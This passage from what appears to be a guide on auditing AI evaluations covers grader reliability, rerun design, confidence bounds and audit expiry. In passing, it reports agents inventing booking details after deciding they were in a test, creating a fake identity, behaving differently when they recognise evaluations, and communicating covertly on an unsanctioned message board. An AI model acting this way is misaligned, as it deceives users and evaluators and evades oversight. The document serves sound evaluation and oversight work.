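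Agreement was much higher in the Singapore–Korea test, probably because its criteria were narrower. The grader had to decide, for example, whether any email disclosed an API key, not whether it disclosed "sensitive information". The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even with narrow criteria, some judgements were difficult. One agent was supposed to summarise a set of reports without revealing the secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The grader marked this as safe handling, while the human reviewer said the attempt hadn't tested the agent's handling of secrets.

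When failures are rare, a grader can have a high agreement rate with the auditor and still miss every failure. A grader that passed every output would agree with 99.3% of the auditor's 3,000 verdicts, because only 21 were failures. Instead of the agreement rate, auditors should report how many true failures the grader caught and how many of its flags were correct.

The British and American institutes' guide to log analysis recommends choosing transcripts for human review from every category of verdict, including borderline cases and those where the grader found nothing. The reviewers shouldn't see the grader's verdicts or know what result the researchers expect, and subjective questions need several reviewers. The guide also suggests rerunning the grader and checking whether it favours long answers or answers from models similar to itself. A grader that has to quote the relevant passage is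 less likely to report something that isn't there.

Finding missed failures takes the most work. Suppose human reviewers in the disputed audit read all 21 flagged outputs and a random 300 of the 2,979 that passed, and find no missed failures. The upper confidence bound on the share of missed failures is about 1%, so the unread outputs could still contain more than 25 of them, more than the auditor found. The auditor can make better use of the reviewers' time by running a second grader and having them read every output on which the two graders disagree, plus a random sample of the rest. This will still miss failures that neither grader recognises.

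### Rerunning the test

If the parties still can't explain the gap, they need new outputs. In the disputed audit, the developer could start by running its own configuration ten times on each of the seven weak prompts. If the prompts fail 30% of the time, these 70 outputs should contain about 21 failures. Even if the failure rate were only 10%, the chance of seeing none would be less than 0.1%. Finding no failures would therefore be strong evidence that the developer and the auditor had tested different systems or scored the outputs differently.

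The 70 outputs can't provide a new overall failure rate, which would require a larger set of new prompts. Some of the seven prompts may have failed more often than usual by chance in the auditor's test, so their failure rate will probably be lower in a rerun.

If two settings differ, such as the system prompt and an output filter, the parties should test all four combinations. Suppose the failure rate falls from 3% to 1% with either the new prompt or the filter, and is also 1% with both. Someone who compared only the original and final configurations could credit the whole improvement to either change. The parties should also alternate between configurations, so that any change the provider makes affects all of them equally.

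If a rerun is impossible because the developer has retired the model version, the auditor should report both results and any causes the parties have ruled out. The auditor should base the verdict on the decision rule, not on an average of the two results, because averaging results from different configurations doesn't estimate the failure rate of either one.

### Results that reproduce and still mislead

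Agreement between laboratories doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. In one of the network's hacking tasks, the instructions referred agents to a file called "encrypt.txt", but its real name was "encrypt.py". In the example Seah and colleagues describe, this error caused 4 of the 10 attempts to fail. Both models also failed another task in all ten attempts. In the transcript the researchers examined, the agent couldn't download a file that they could open in an ordinary browser. Another laboratory that copied these tasks and their environment would probably have reproduced the failures and could have blamed the models.

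Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. In the Singapore–Korea exercise, one agent couldn't open a flight-booking site, decided it was in a "demo/test environment", and invented the reservation details. In the network's earlier exercise, an agent created a fake identity for a Social Security number application while cautioning people to use such simulations responsibly.

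Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that knows nobody will be harmed may be more willing to commit fraud, while one that expects its developer to check its answers may be more careful. If a model recognises the test every time, every laboratory will get the same misleading result.

The NAAIMES guidance asks evaluators to report any transcript in which a model says it is being tested, but warns that a model may be aware of this without saying so. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment and found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more worrying tendencies. METR would be more concerned if a future model showed far less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to hide it.

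An auditor can test whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by running two versions of each task, one with obvious signs of a test and one with realistic names, dates and files. If the failure rate is 0.5% with the signs and 3% without them, the model probably behaves better when it recognises a test. Equal rates are weaker evidence that recognition makes no difference, because the model may recognise both versions as tests. Comparing test results with records of real use would help more, but usually only the developer has those records.

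The usual confidence bounds also assume that runs are independent. In August 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a shared, unsanctioned message board. Less dramatic links, such as a shared account or leftover files, can also let one attempt influence the next. When runs fall into groups of *m* that influence each other, the effective number of independent runs is

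n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same group. With 3,000 runs in groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.05, there are effectively about 500 independent runs. If none of the 3,000 failed, the upper confidence bound would be about 0.6% instead of 0.1%.

Auditors rarely know ρ in advance, so it is better to prevent the problem. They can give each run a fresh environment and new accounts, try to send a message between environments before the test, and search the transcripts for information that an agent could only have got from another run.

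### When an audit expires

An audit result should expire when the tested configuration changes in a way that could affect the claim. Repeating the whole audit after every small change would be wasteful, so the agreement between auditor and developer could match the response to the change:

| What changed | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Repeat the whole test with new prompts |
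| System prompt, tools or scaffold | Rerun the original test items and add new ones for any new tool |
| Safeguards | Rerun the tests that relied on them |
| Serving software, chips or numerical precision | Compare a sample of outputs, and rerun the test if they differ |
| Grading model or rubric | Check the grader against human labels again and rescore the stored transcripts |
| New attack method, or a serious incident | Test that type of failure |
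| New languages or types of user | Test prompts that represent the new use |
| New evidence that the model recognises the test | Redesign the test before relying on the result |

A new grader can change the results even if the audited system stays the same. In the essay-marking study, upgrading a grader to a newer version from the same family shifted its scores by up to 13% of the scale. Another version became unavailable to the researchers partway through the study. They recommend scoring a fixed set of examples on a schedule to detect such shifts, and found that a set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts.

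The developer should have to tell the auditor about any change listed in the table that it makes or learns of. Some changes happen by accident or at another company, so the audit also needs an expiry date and monitoring until then. Suppose an audited system fails 0.5% of the time. Each week, the auditor could send the public service 300 new prompts from the same category and investigate when five or more produce failures. That would cause about one false alarm a year. If the failure rate rose to 2%, the auditor would have about a 70% chance of noticing in the first week and more than a 90% chance within two. After an alarm, the auditor should mark the result as suspended until a full rerun is complete, although the alarm wouldn't prove that the claim had become false.
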